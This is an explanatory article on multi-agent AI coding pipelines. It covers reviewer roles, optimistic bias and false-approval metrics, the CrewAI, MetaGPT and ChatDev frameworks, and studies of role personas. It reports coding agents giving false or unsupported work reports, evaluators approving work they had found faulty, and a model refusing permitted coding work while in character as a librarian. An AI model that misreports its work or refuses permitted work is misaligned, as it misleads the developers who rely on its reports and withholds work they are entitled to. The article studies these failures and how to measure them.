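# Multi-agent LLM pipelines for software development: roles, review loops and whether separate agents reduce optimistic bias

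## What is a multi-agent coding pipeline, and what is it supposed to fix?

A multi-agent coding pipeline divides a programming task among several AI agents, typically a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, and passes the work from one to the next. People build these pipelines because they expect specialists to produce better software than one generalist, and because they expect an agent that did not write the code to judge it less favourably than its author would.

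Each agent runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text and code to continue the text it receives. On its own, a language model can only produce text. An *agent* is a language model running in a loop with instructions, a context and tools. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a file editor or a test runner. The model writes a request to use one, the surrounding software carries it out, and the output comes back as more text for the model to read. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition, in which an agent consists of a model, its tools and an "orchestration" layer that keeps the loop going until the agent reaches its goal.

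The *context* is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. In a coding session, that includes every message, every file the agent has read and every command output, according to Anthropic's user guide to its coding agent, Claude Code. It also includes the agent's own earlier claims, so when an agent reviews its work at the end of a session, its arguments for that work are already in the context.

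A *pipeline* is several agent steps joined by rules that set which agent acts next and what each agent sees. The agents may all run on one model (a same-model pipeline) or on more than one (a mixed-model pipeline).

### A fix that did not work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a real example of the problem. A developer told a coding agent that a program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked its table-creation routine only after the developer complained. The routine was discarding every block of database commands because each one began with a comment.

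So the agent had changed the code, but its claim that the change solved the problem was false, and it took a human to find out. Yang and colleagues also annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, about 37%. (This does not mean that 37% of the work was broken. A report also counts if it asserts more than the agent's records establish, even where the code turns out to be fine.)

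In a pipeline, a planner turns the complaint about the same bug into a short specification: after a restart, the tables exist and the errors are gone. A programmer edits the code, and a tester restarts the server on an empty database and checks the result. A reviewer compares the change with the specification and either approves it or returns it to the programmer with feedback for another try. The tester would have caught this bug immediately. The reviewer might have missed it, because the fault lay in how the routine treated comments, which is easy to overlook when skimming the new startup code.

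### Two claims that usually arrive together

The first claim is that specialised roles raise quality. Yin and colleagues give the standard version, in which the system gains from having each agent concentrate on one kind of task but needs more coordination and computation. Frameworks such as CrewAI, MetaGPT and ChatDev are based on this claim. Testing it requires a *single-agent baseline*, which is one agent with the same task, model and tools.

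The second claim is that separating the author from the judge reduces *optimistic bias*, the tendency to approve or overrate defective work more often when judging it as one's own than when judging it independently. An engineer at Anthropic who built a planner, generator and evaluator pipeline in 2026 reports that agents confidently praise their own output even when a human can see that it is mediocre. The engineer calls separation "a strong lever", but cautions that the separate evaluator is still a language model and still inclined to be generous. The engineer found it much easier to tune the separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

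The same account shows how hard it is to test the two claims separately. The engineer asked a single agent and the full pipeline to build a tool for making retro video games. The game responded to the player's input in the pipeline's version but not in the single agent's. But the pipeline also had a planner that expanded a one-sentence request into a 16-feature specification, an evaluator that clicked through the running program in a browser, and a far larger budget. Any of these could have made the difference, and the engineer ran each setup only once. The result is decent evidence that something in the pipeline helped, but very little evidence for either claim alone.

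In early runs, the evaluator would identify real faults in work it had not written, then reason its way to approving the work anyway. This leniency extends to everyone's work, so correcting optimistic bias would not remove it.

### Making optimistic bias measurable

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions, and each needs its own rate:

- **False approval rate** = defective work the reviewer passes ÷ all defective work.
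- **False alarm rate** = correct work the reviewer rejects ÷ all correct work.

Optimistic bias is then a difference between two false approval rates:

- **Optimistic bias** = false approval rate when the judge is the author − false approval rate when the judge is independent, *on the same work*.

The last condition matters most. Suppose an agent approves 50% of its own defective patches (a patch is a set of changes to the code), while a separate reviewer approves 30% of the defective patches written by some other agent. The whole gap could be due to the second batch having more obvious bugs.

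Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compare a model's ratings of the same work in different settings. The model produces a patch and then rates it in the same response, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch is part of the user's message. Because the patch is identical, any difference in the ratings must come from the apparent authorship and the surrounding conversation. This differs from self-preference, in which a model favours its own style when choosing among several answers. They found more favourable ratings when the model was in the author's position, mostly for work it had just produced. Attributing somebody else's patch to the model had much less effect, so an experiment that relies on patches the model didn't write can miss the bias almost entirely.

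Optimistic bias is only one reason bad code gets through. If a model wrongly believes that a library function never returns an empty value, it will approve the resulting bug whether it reviews the code as the author or as a separate reviewer. Its measured bias on that bug is zero, but its false approval rate is 100%. Two judges that fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance have *correlated errors*, which hiding the author's identity does not fix.

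### Why a harsher reviewer need not be a better one

Separating the judge and telling it to be strict will nearly always reduce false approvals. So would rejecting everything. Take an invented batch of 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 defective, and three possible reviewers:

| | Author reviewing itself | Harsh reviewer | Discerning reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective patches approved (of 40) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
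| Correct patches rejected (of 60) | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| False approval rate | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Right verdicts (of 100) | 74 | 60 | 84 |
| Defective share of approved patches | 27% | 25% | 16% |

The harsh reviewer halves the false approval rate but gives fewer right verdicts than the author did, so the false approval rate alone would make it look better than it is. The patches it approves are about as likely to be defective as the author's (10 of 40, against 20 of 74). It approves fewer patches without being much better at telling good ones from bad. It avoids 10 false approvals but adds 24 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed defect does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection. The discerning reviewer is better however the two errors are weighted.

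False alarms harm a pipeline because each one sends the programmer back to change code that already worked. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that chasing all of them leads to over-engineering. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took one correct and one buggy solution to each of more than 700 small programming tasks and asked five models whether the code met the requirement, without running it. The models misjudged correct code more often when they were also asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation and the programs were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current pipelines, but evaluations still need to report both how often a reviewer rejects correct code and how often it misses bugs.

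### Four things "a separate agent" can mean

When someone says that a separate agent checked the code, they may mean any of four arrangements.

A role prompt tells an agent which job it has. A pipeline can change the same model's role prompt from "you are a programmer" to "you are a senior code reviewer", possibly within the same conversation. If the conversation carries over, the reviewer can still see all the reasoning that led to a mistake.

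A session with a fresh context receives the work to be judged but not the conversation that produced it. In Claude Code, for instance, a review subagent (a helper agent with its own context) gets only the changed lines and the criteria. This removes the author's justifications, but the model is the same, so if a requirement was easy to misread, the reviewer may well misread it the same way.

**Another model** judges the work, one from a different developer or at least with different training. The hope is that it has different blind spots, which can be tested by measuring how correlated the two models' errors are.

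**An external test** runs the code and returns pass or fail, with no language model judging the result. The test still needs a source for the correct output, which software engineers call the *test oracle*, and it is only as independent as that source. An agent that writes its own tests can build its misreading of the task into them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same software over several stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Running the project's existing tests is better but can still miss errors. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), agents built on Qwen3.6-27B often ran the exact test file or module that held the hidden tests, and 28% of the patches that passed at that point still failed the hidden tests.

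Real pipelines tend to change several of these at once. A mixed-model pipeline usually gives its reviewer a new role prompt, a fresh context and a different model, so when it beats self-review, we can't tell which change caused the improvement. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes one at a time.

A pipeline's own approval is also no substitute for an external test. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) evaluates teams of coding agents that must get a patch reviewed, approved and signed off before their workflow counts as complete. Among completed runs, the patch was correct 36.7% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol, 27.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 18.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Many of the failures were patches that could not be applied to the codebase, which trying to apply them would have revealed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 38% of correct patches came from teams that never finished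 the sign-off.

### The benchmarks, and what a resolved rate leaves out

Most of the evidence on pipelines comes from three benchmarks.

*HumanEval* consists of 164 short handwritten problems, each of which requires a single Python function that is then checked with tests. Models have probably seen much of it in training. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found that, in HumanEval and a similar set, models did far better on problems resembling their training data than on the rest.

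*SWE-bench Verified* has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else broke. OpenAI, which curated the set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reports that 59.4% of 138 tasks that one OpenAI model often failed had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. It also reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could recall some of the original fixes or task texts.

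*SWE-bench Pro* is a harder successor with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of them private. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files (Deng, Da et al., 2025). OpenAI recommended it as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

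The usual score on the two SWE-bench sets is the *resolved rate*, the share of tasks whose hidden tests pass after the agent's change. The flaws matter somewhat less when comparing a pipeline with a single-agent baseline than they do for a headline score, because both sides run on the same tasks and, in a fair comparison, the same model. But they can still hide the benefit of review. If the model remembers the fix, a reviewer has nothing to add, and if the tests reject correct solutions, better reviewing cannot raise the score. Newer benchmarks try to avoid these flaws. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes one with 100 tasks by practising engineers and graders that also check for anything a maintainer would refuse to merge. The best model scores 67.3% on it.

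Even with perfect tests, a resolved rate would not show whether maintainers would accept the patches or how much they cost to produce. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, without saying who wrote them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches that the projects had accepted. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, as they could in a review loop. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, points out that HumanEval and SWE-bench were designed for single agents and record neither the tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) used for coordination nor what happens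 when one agent gets stuck.

The resolved rate also does not measure how good the reviewer is. A pipeline that resolves 60% of its tasks might have a reviewer that catches most defects or one that approves every patch. Measuring the false approval and false alarm rates requires recording the reviewer's verdict on each patch and comparing it with the hidden test results. Flawed tests distort these rates too, because when a correct patch fails a flawed test, the reviewer's correct approval is counted as a false approval.

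## How do frameworks such as CrewAI, MetaGPT and ChatDev divide the work?

A multi-agent coding framework turns one request into a series of calls to a language model. Each call gets its own instructions plus some of the text from earlier calls, and frameworks differ largely in which text they pass on. CrewAI, an open-source Python framework, leaves most of these choices to the developer. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than twenty updates to version 1.15 since its release in June 2026.

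### Agents and tasks in CrewAI

Suppose a company wants a function that counts the working days between two dates for its leave-booking page. In CrewAI, a developer could set up a team of agents, called a crew, with a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, and give each agent one task.

Every CrewAI agent needs a role (its job), a goal (what it should try to achieve) and a backstory (a few sentences of made-up experience). Everything else is optional. According to CrewAI's *Agents* page, an agent has no tools unless the developer lists some, and it runs on a shared default model unless the developer names another. CrewAI has also withdrawn its built-in tool for running code and now points developers to outside services that run it in isolation. So an agent with only the role "tester" can write tests but can't run them, and at best it can read the code and guess whether they would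 pass.

A CrewAI task needs a description, which gives the instructions, and an expected output, which describes the finished result. Leaving out the expected output causes an error, according to skills.sh's *CrewAI Task Design Guide* (2026), a copy of CrewAI's own guide that its maintainers checked against the software in October.

CrewAI's advice on how much roles matter is a little mixed. Its *Crafting Effective Agents* page claims, without giving measurements, that agents do significantly better with specialised roles than with general ones, but it also recommends putting 80% of the effort into the tasks and only 20% into the agents. Another CrewAI guide tells developers to default to a single agent and add more only when the work splits, for instance because the parts need different tools or permissions.

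### How the fields become a prompt

The model never receives a "role" or a "goal" as such. CrewAI pastes the fields into a template, and the result is ordinary text. A user of CrewAI's forum copied out some of the default templates in *Agents ignore custom_system_template and custom_prompt_template*. One of them opens with "You are {role}. {backstory}" and goes on to "Your personal goal is: {goal}". For the tester, that would produce something like this:

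> You are a tester of Python date functions. You have spent ten years finding errors in payroll software. Your personal goal is: find dates for which the function returns the wrong number.

The task goes into a separate template, after the words "Current Task:". (The post is undated, and the template with the role in it is for a lightweight type of agent without tools, so the wording in a current crew may differ.)

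CrewAI also adds instructions that the developer didn't write, and its *Customizing Prompts* page lists several. An agent without tools gets a line insisting on the required format because "my job depends on it!", and an agent with tools gets a layout for writing down a thought, a tool name and the tool's input. The page recommends printing the full prompt before putting a crew into production. The forum user had done so and found that CrewAI was still sending its default templates instead of the custom ones.

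If the programmer and the reviewer share a model and a set of tools, then, they differ only in a few sentences of role text and in the task and context that follow. (Whether the role text makes a model any better at the job is an empirical question, and the documentation doesn't settle it.)

### What passes from one task to the next

By default, a crew runs its tasks sequentially, in the order the developer listed them. CrewAI's *Processes* page describes the output of one task as context for the next, and Implexa's *CrewAI Task Design Guide* specifies that each task receives the outputs of all earlier tasks. The developer can narrow this with a task's `context` field. A reviewer whose `context` lists only the programming task gets the code but not the plan or the test report.

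CrewAI passes only a task's output to the next task. The reviewer doesn't see the programmer's abandoned attempts or tool calls, so it starts with a nearly fresh context even if the pipeline's developer didn't plan for that. The context isn't completely fresh because the programmer often argues in its final answer that the code is correct. If it ends with "weekends and both end dates are handled", the reviewer reads that claim alongside the code.

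Two settings on the *Agents* page can also undermine the separation between writing and reviewing. With memory on, an agent keeps context across interactions, so one that writes the code and then reviews it may carry its earlier thinking into the review. By default, CrewAI also summarises text that grows too long for the model, so a reviewer of a very large change could be judging a summary of it. The documentation advises against automatic summarising for code review, where a missing detail can matter.

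A crew can also be hierarchical. In this setup, a manager agent assigns the tasks instead of the developer, matching them to each agent's abilities, and then checks the results, as CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* page explains. The developer either defines the manager or names a model from which CrewAI builds one. Because the manager also planned and delegated the work, its check probably won't reveal a mistake in the plan.

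Agents can also call on each other during a task if the developer allows it. CrewAI's *Collaboration* page describes two tools for this, one to delegate work and one to ask a question. With both, the calling agent writes the request, supplies the context and names the coworker. This is a weak form of review because the agent whose work is being checked chooses the question and the evidence. If a programmer agent asks the reviewer to confirm that its code handles weekends correctly, public holidays may never come up.

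### Checks on a task's output

CrewAI can check a task's output with a *guardrail* before passing it on. The guardrail either accepts the output or returns an error message to the agent, which then tries again, up to three times by default. CrewAI's *Tasks* page describes two kinds of guardrail that share this retry mechanism but provide very different evidence that an output is correct.

The developer can write a guardrail as a Python function. The function could, for example, serve as an external test by running the code against a set of dates with known answers.

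The developer can also write a guardrail as a sentence, such as "the function must count both end dates". CrewAI then checks the output against it with a new prompt to the same language model that the agent uses.

There is also a setting that makes a task wait for a person to review the result.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev

MetaGPT (Hong and colleagues, 2023) and ChatDev (Qian and colleagues, 2023) made this way of working popular, and both copied the organisation of a software company. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) group the two as systems that simulate human ways of organising development, such as the waterfall model, in which each stage finishes before the next begins. They add that such systems focus on dividing up the work, while single-agent systems focus on better tools.

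MetaGPT's agents coordinate through documents. Their role prompts set out a standard operating procedure, a fixed sequence of steps with a prescribed product at each one. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design with a list of files and interfaces, a project manager splits the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, stresses that these documents have to exist before any programming starts. The agents publish them to a shared message pool rather than sending them to each other directly. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of message its role needs, so the engineer gets the design without having to read everything that led up to it.

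ChatDev's agents work through conversation. Its "chat chain" divides development into design, coding and testing, splits each phase into smaller steps, and assigns two agents to each step. One gives instructions and the other carries them out, over several turns, until they agree on a result. During code review, for example, the reviewer gives instructions and the programmer revises the code. Only the result passes to the next step, not the full conversation. To reduce invented or incomplete code, ChatDev also lets the agent carrying out the instructions ask for missing details before it answers.

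ChatDev and MetaGPT differ in how independently they check code. ChatDev's reviewer has its own role prompt but shares a conversation with the programmer, so it reads the programmer's replies and explanations, and after the first turn its context is hardly fresh. MetaGPT's quality engineer works more independently, from published code and documents, but the whole team builds on one requirements document and will inherit any mistake in it. In the main experiments, each system ran all its roles on one underlying model.

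### Subagents in coding products

Current coding products often use one main agent that works with the user and starts subagents when needed, instead of a fixed team of agents. Claude Code, for example, starts subagents for review.

A developer defines a subagent in a short text file. Agent Skills' *Agent Design Best Practices* gives a typical layout, with a name, a description of when to use the subagent, and a list of permitted tools. Optional lines set the model, a turn limit and a permission mode, which controls, for example, whether the subagent may accept its own edits. The rest of the file becomes the subagent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else.

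A reviewer without an editing tool can't edit the code, whereas one that is only told not to edit it might still do so. The reviewer in the guide's example has only tools for reading and searching files, however, so it also can't run the tests. The model setting defaults to "inherit", which selects the main agent's model, so a subagent reviewer usually has a fresh context but not a different model.

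As with delegation in CrewAI, the main agent writes the message that starts the subagent. If the main agent also wrote the code, a reviewing subagent gets its description of the job from the agent whose work it is reviewing, unless the developer has set the review criteria in the subagent's file.

### The general form

All of these designs fit one definition, which *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) sets out. A pipeline is a directed graph *G* = (*N*, *E*), where *N* is the set of agents and *E* the set of connections between them. Each agent is a triple

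*n* = (*b*, *p*, *t*)

where *b* is the base model, *p* the role prompt and *t* the set of tools. The edges in *E* carry messages from one agent to another. An edge can also hold ordinary code that changes a message on the way or decides where it goes next, which is how a pipeline gets branches and loops.

A same-model pipeline has the same *b* in every agent, and a mixed-model pipeline has at least two different ones. The paper's terms for these are "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous". A CrewAI crew uses one model until the developer gives an agent a different one. Most existing systems are same-model, partly because choosing a model for every role multiplies the number of designs to try.

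The definition also shows what each of the four kinds of separation changes. A new role prompt changes *p*, and another model changes *b*. A fresh context changes neither, because it depends on which messages the edges carry. An external test can sit in *t*, where an agent runs it and interprets the result, or on an edge, where plain code uses the result to send the work forward or back.

Changing how agents hand work to each other can have large effects. Barrak tested a three-step pipeline on multiple-choice questions, in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor gets the question and the planner's answer, and a critic gets the question and both answers. Barrak ran several combinations of models, including GPT-4o in every role and a different model in each role, with two kinds of handoff. The simple handoff passed on the previous answer, and the structured one also validated each output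 and kept it in a consistent format. With a Claude Sonnet model in all three roles, the structured handoff raised accuracy on Python reasoning questions from 61% to 98%, but accuracy on formal logic questions stayed at about 80%. Only the handoff changed, so it caused the gain. Because the gain was large on one set of questions and absent on the other, it probably had more to do with preventing answers from getting garbled between agents than with better reasoning.

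*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* also proves that, under certain conditions, a pipeline whose agents all use the same model is equivalent to one agent that switches between role prompts. The tools must be deterministic, the routing must depend only on the visible history and tool results, and the model must choose its words by a fixed rule or with the same random numbers in both cases. The model then receives the same role prompt and history at each step in both setups, so it gives the same reply and the next history is also the same.

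The equivalence holds only if every role works from the whole history. If the pipeline hides the programmer's conversation from the reviewer, the reviewer's prompt differs from the one a single agent would send. A single agent could wipe its history before reviewing, but it would then have a fresh context, and calling it one agent or two would only be a matter of labels. So the proof shows that role prompts alone don't require separate agents. It doesn't settle whether a fresh context helps, and it doesn't apply to pipelines that mix models. Even in the paper's experiments the match is only approximate, because the single agent receives each new role prompt as a user message at the end of the conversation, not as a system prompt.

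### The working-days function, call by call

In a plain sequential setup of the same leave-page crew, all the agents use one model. The developer has given the tester a tool for running code and has put the company's request only in the planner's task description. The request is to count the working days between two dates, so that staff can see how much leave a booking will use.

The planner writes a short specification: `working_days(start, end)` returns the number of weekdays from the start date to the end date, inclusive. The specification is wrong because it omits public holidays. For Monday 21 to Friday 25 December 2026, the function returns 5, but booking that week off uses only 4 days of leave in an office that closes on Christmas Day.

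The programmer then writes this:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def working_days(start, end):
    count, day = 0, start
    while day < end:
        if day.weekday() < 5:
            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

It adds that weekends are skipped and both dates count. The claim about both dates is false, because the loop stops before the end date. For Monday 7 to Friday 11 December, the function returns 4, but the specification requires 5.

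| Call | What it receives, besides its own role prompt and task | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The company's request | Anything about the office calendar |
| Programmer | The plan | The request itself |
| Tester | The plan, the code and the programmer's closing claim | The request, and the programmer's earlier attempts |
| Reviewer | The plan, the code, the closing claim and the test report | The request, and the other agents' working |

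The tester runs the function on that week and gets 4. The plan's answer is 5, so the tester reports a failure. If it couldn't run the code, it would have had to spot a `<` that should be `<=`. If it had worked out the expected answer from the code instead of the plan, it could have written 4 into the test, and the faulty function would have passed.

The failure report then goes to the reviewer, because review is the next task on the list. The reviewer can reject the code, but the programmer has finished, and a sequential crew has no step that returns to an earlier task. The developer has to add a loop, for instance by letting the reviewer delegate or by writing a program around the crew. Another option is a function guardrail on the programming task that runs the code on a few dates with known answers. The wrong count then goes straight back to the programmer, which changes `<` to `<=`.

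The code now matches the plan, the tester's tests pass, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong. But the function still charges the employee for Christmas Day, because each agent after the planner judged correctness by the plan.

The agents in this crew are less separate than their job titles suggest, judged by the four kinds of separation. Each agent has its own role prompt. The reviewer's context is fairly fresh, but it includes the programmer's false claim about the dates, which the developer could keep out by asking for only code in the expected output. All the agents use the same model, although changing that takes only one setting. The crew does run the tests, but their expected answers come from the plan, so the tests are independent of the programmer but not the planner.

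The off-by-one bug and the missing holidays therefore need different remedies. Running the code on a single week was enough to expose the bug. For the holidays, the developer could pass the original request to the reviewer, which might connect "how much leave a booking will use" with the office calendar. But it might instead read "working days" as the planner did, since it is the same model. A test case from the personnel department, with 21 to 25 December as the input and 4 as the expected answer, would catch the mistake however the models read the phrase.

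## Does giving an agent a role make it better at that role?

The tester in the leave-page crew found the off-by-one bug by running the function. It also had a role prompt about ten years of finding errors in payroll software, which may have contributed nothing. Developers call an agent "specialised" when they have changed any of five things about it:

- its stated identity, as in "you are a tester";
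- its method, for instance a list of dates to try;
- its information, such as the office's holiday calendar;
- its tools and permissions, such as a test runner, or no access to the file editor;
- the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as when developers train separate models for testing and repair.

CrewAI's role and backstory fields mostly describe who the agent is, while the task description can tell it how to do the work. A typical "tester agent" differs from a plain agent in several such respects at once.

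### Labels, procedures and tools

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) varied most of these separately in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*. They used the same model throughout, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), to write machine-learning programs that each learn to predict one column of a dataset from the others. They then ran the programs and scored the predictions.

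The study used five datasets and five identities: no role, data scientist, researcher, data analyst and engineer. It tested each identity in four conditions. In the first, the agent got only the label. In the second, it also had to write its own plan before coding. In the third, it got a procedure written by experts. In the fourth, it got a tool that reports each column's type, number of distinct values and amount of missing data.

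The table shows F1 scores for the four datasets where the program had to predict a category. F1 combines the share of the program's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. The ranges cover the scores for the four professional labels.

| What the agent got | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
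| Label | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Label and its own plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Expert procedure, no label | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert procedure and label | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Dataset tool, no label | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Dataset tool and label | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

The role label alone had essentially no effect. The scores are so close that the model probably wrote much the same program whatever role it was given. Having the model write its own plan didn't help either. The expert procedure, without a label, added about 30 points on WiFi and Volkert and 54 on Yelp. On the fifth dataset, where the program had to predict a number, the error barely changed in nearly every setup.

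Adding labels to the procedure seemed to raise scores by 2 to 4 points on EU-IT and Yelp. But Orogat and colleagues ran each setup only once, and when they repeated a different experiment five times, accuracy varied by up to 4.1 points, so these gains could easily be noise.

The dataset tool helped on WiFi, made no difference on Yelp and Volkert, and hurt on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues quote a rise from 37.3 to 78.6 on WiFi and a fall to 18.7 on EU-IT, but the 78.6 came with the best label and the 18.7 with the worst. Without a label, scores with the tool were 62.0 on WiFi and 25.6 on EU-IT. Their explanation is that a tool helps when the agent lacks information and a procedure helps when it lacks a method, which fits the table reasonably well.

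These were data-science tasks on a small model, and the size of the gain may not carry over to coding pipelines. A stronger model may already follow most of the procedure without being told, in which case spelling it out would help less. (The perfect Yelp score is also suspicious. One possibility is that the procedure led the programs to a column that gives the star rating away. The gains on WiFi and Volkert don't depend on this.)

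Giving an agent a tool doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it, either. In a trip-planning example from the same paper, GPT-4o-mini never called the search tool when the instructions presented it as optional, so it failed to produce a valid plan. It called the tool when the instructions named it as the way to get prices. Claude Opus 5 called it under both wordings.

Orogat and colleagues also tested planning as a separate step, using ten models and three sets of maths and commonsense questions. CrewAI's planning feature requires the plan in a fixed format, which weaker models often got wrong. Qwen-7B did so on 84.7% of the questions in one maths set. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, always followed the format, but their accuracy was about the same or slightly lower with a plan, and they took 2.5 to 15 times as long. These questions are short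 enough for a strong model to plan on its own, so the result is weak evidence about planners for large code changes.

### Expert personas on other tasks

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas, which are role prompts that assign expertise, on nine open-weight models. The test used 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, accuracy improved or didn't change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Clear improvements were less common. Even Llama-3.1-70B, which did best, improved on only 37% of the tasks with its most helpful kind of persona.

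The personas that helped on average were the ones tailored to each question, such as "an expert in ancient history". Another model wrote these after reading the question, so they also gave a hint about its field, and the gain may come from that hint as much as from the role. The gain was small, with each step towards a narrower expert adding about 0.8 percentage points.

When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst cases. The 30-point figure exaggerates the typical harm because they scored each model on the worst of twelve names or six colours. MetaGPT also gives its agents names, and CrewAI requires a backstory. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that the original MetaGPT experiments had no comparison without personas, so those results can't show whether the personas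 helped.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found clearer losses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. An expert persona also lowered scores on a small set of coding questions by 0.65 points out of 10, though it raised scores for extracting information from text by the same amount. Two of the six models were trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. On these, every persona raised the coding score, even when its expertise wasn't in coding, so the extra text in the prompt seems to have helped.

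The most worrying result for pipelines is that models followed explicit instructions less reliably when given a role. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran real user requests with and without their assigned roles on eight models, with about 2,680 conversations per model. They added constraints that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. With a role, the share of replies that met every constraint fell by 17 to 30 percentage points on every model. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 78% to 58%.

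With the same roles, most models got higher marks from a language-model judge for depth and for complete, usable output, though Claude Sonnet 4.6's depth score did not improve and its score for complete output fell slightly. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off with GPT-4o mini on 1,140 questions. With the best-matched expert role, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, which left the overall score almost unchanged.

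In a design discussion, more depth may make up for the loss. But a programmer agent works under many explicit constraints, such as a function's name or the files it may change, and breaking one can make the whole task fail. Ji and colleagues tested chat requests, not work in a code repository, so the loss could be smaller in a repository.

### Personas that write or review code

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested personas on programming directly in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve short tasks in Python and TypeScript, either with no persona or with one of three: a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer or a research librarian. Each model did each task five times per condition, for 480 answers in all. Each persona was several paragraphs of biography with no instructions about how to code.

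Without a persona, Opus passed 92% of the tests and GPT-5.5 passed 97%. No persona improved either score. Opus scored 87% with the thorough engineer persona and 90% with the minimalist one. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit, because both models were already close to the maximum. Personas might still help on harder tasks.

Salomon and colleagues included the librarian persona as a control, similar in length but with no mention of engineering. Opus's score fell to 67%. In 55 of its 60 answers it added an in-character disclaimer, typically that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and in 12 it wrote no code. GPT-5.5 ignored the persona and scored about 95%. The researchers tested only one such persona and noticed the refusals only when they read the answers afterwards, but the gap between the two models is large. In a mixed-model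 pipeline, the same role text could change one agent's behaviour a lot and another's hardly at all.

The minimalist engineer persona also made Opus's answers 30% shorter. Its biography describes his code as usually shorter than his teammates', so Opus may simply have followed that sentence.

There is much less evidence on reviewers. In August 2026 a blogger, clementzach, had two cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, solve about 400 short Python problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer's persona was either a cautious, thorough coder or a creative one with less regard for convention. In 535 reviews of buggy code, the creative persona had about 19% higher odds of catching the bug than the cautious one, a difference of roughly three or four percentage points (p = 0.019). The share of programs that were still wrong after the review and any fixes didn't change. The cautious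 persona wrote all the code, so the creative reviewer may have done better because it was creative or just because it differed from the author. Every reviewer had a persona, so the experiment didn't compare having one with having none.

*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) compared male, female and neutral reviewer personas on code that worked equally well. Approval rates differed between personas for some providers' models, most of all for those hosted by Groq, but not for Anthropic's. So a persona detail unrelated to code quality can change a reviewer's verdicts. Neither test compared the label "senior code reviewer" with no label to see whether it lowers the false approval rate without raising the false alarm rate, which is what developers who write such prompts hope for.

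### What else a role prompt can carry

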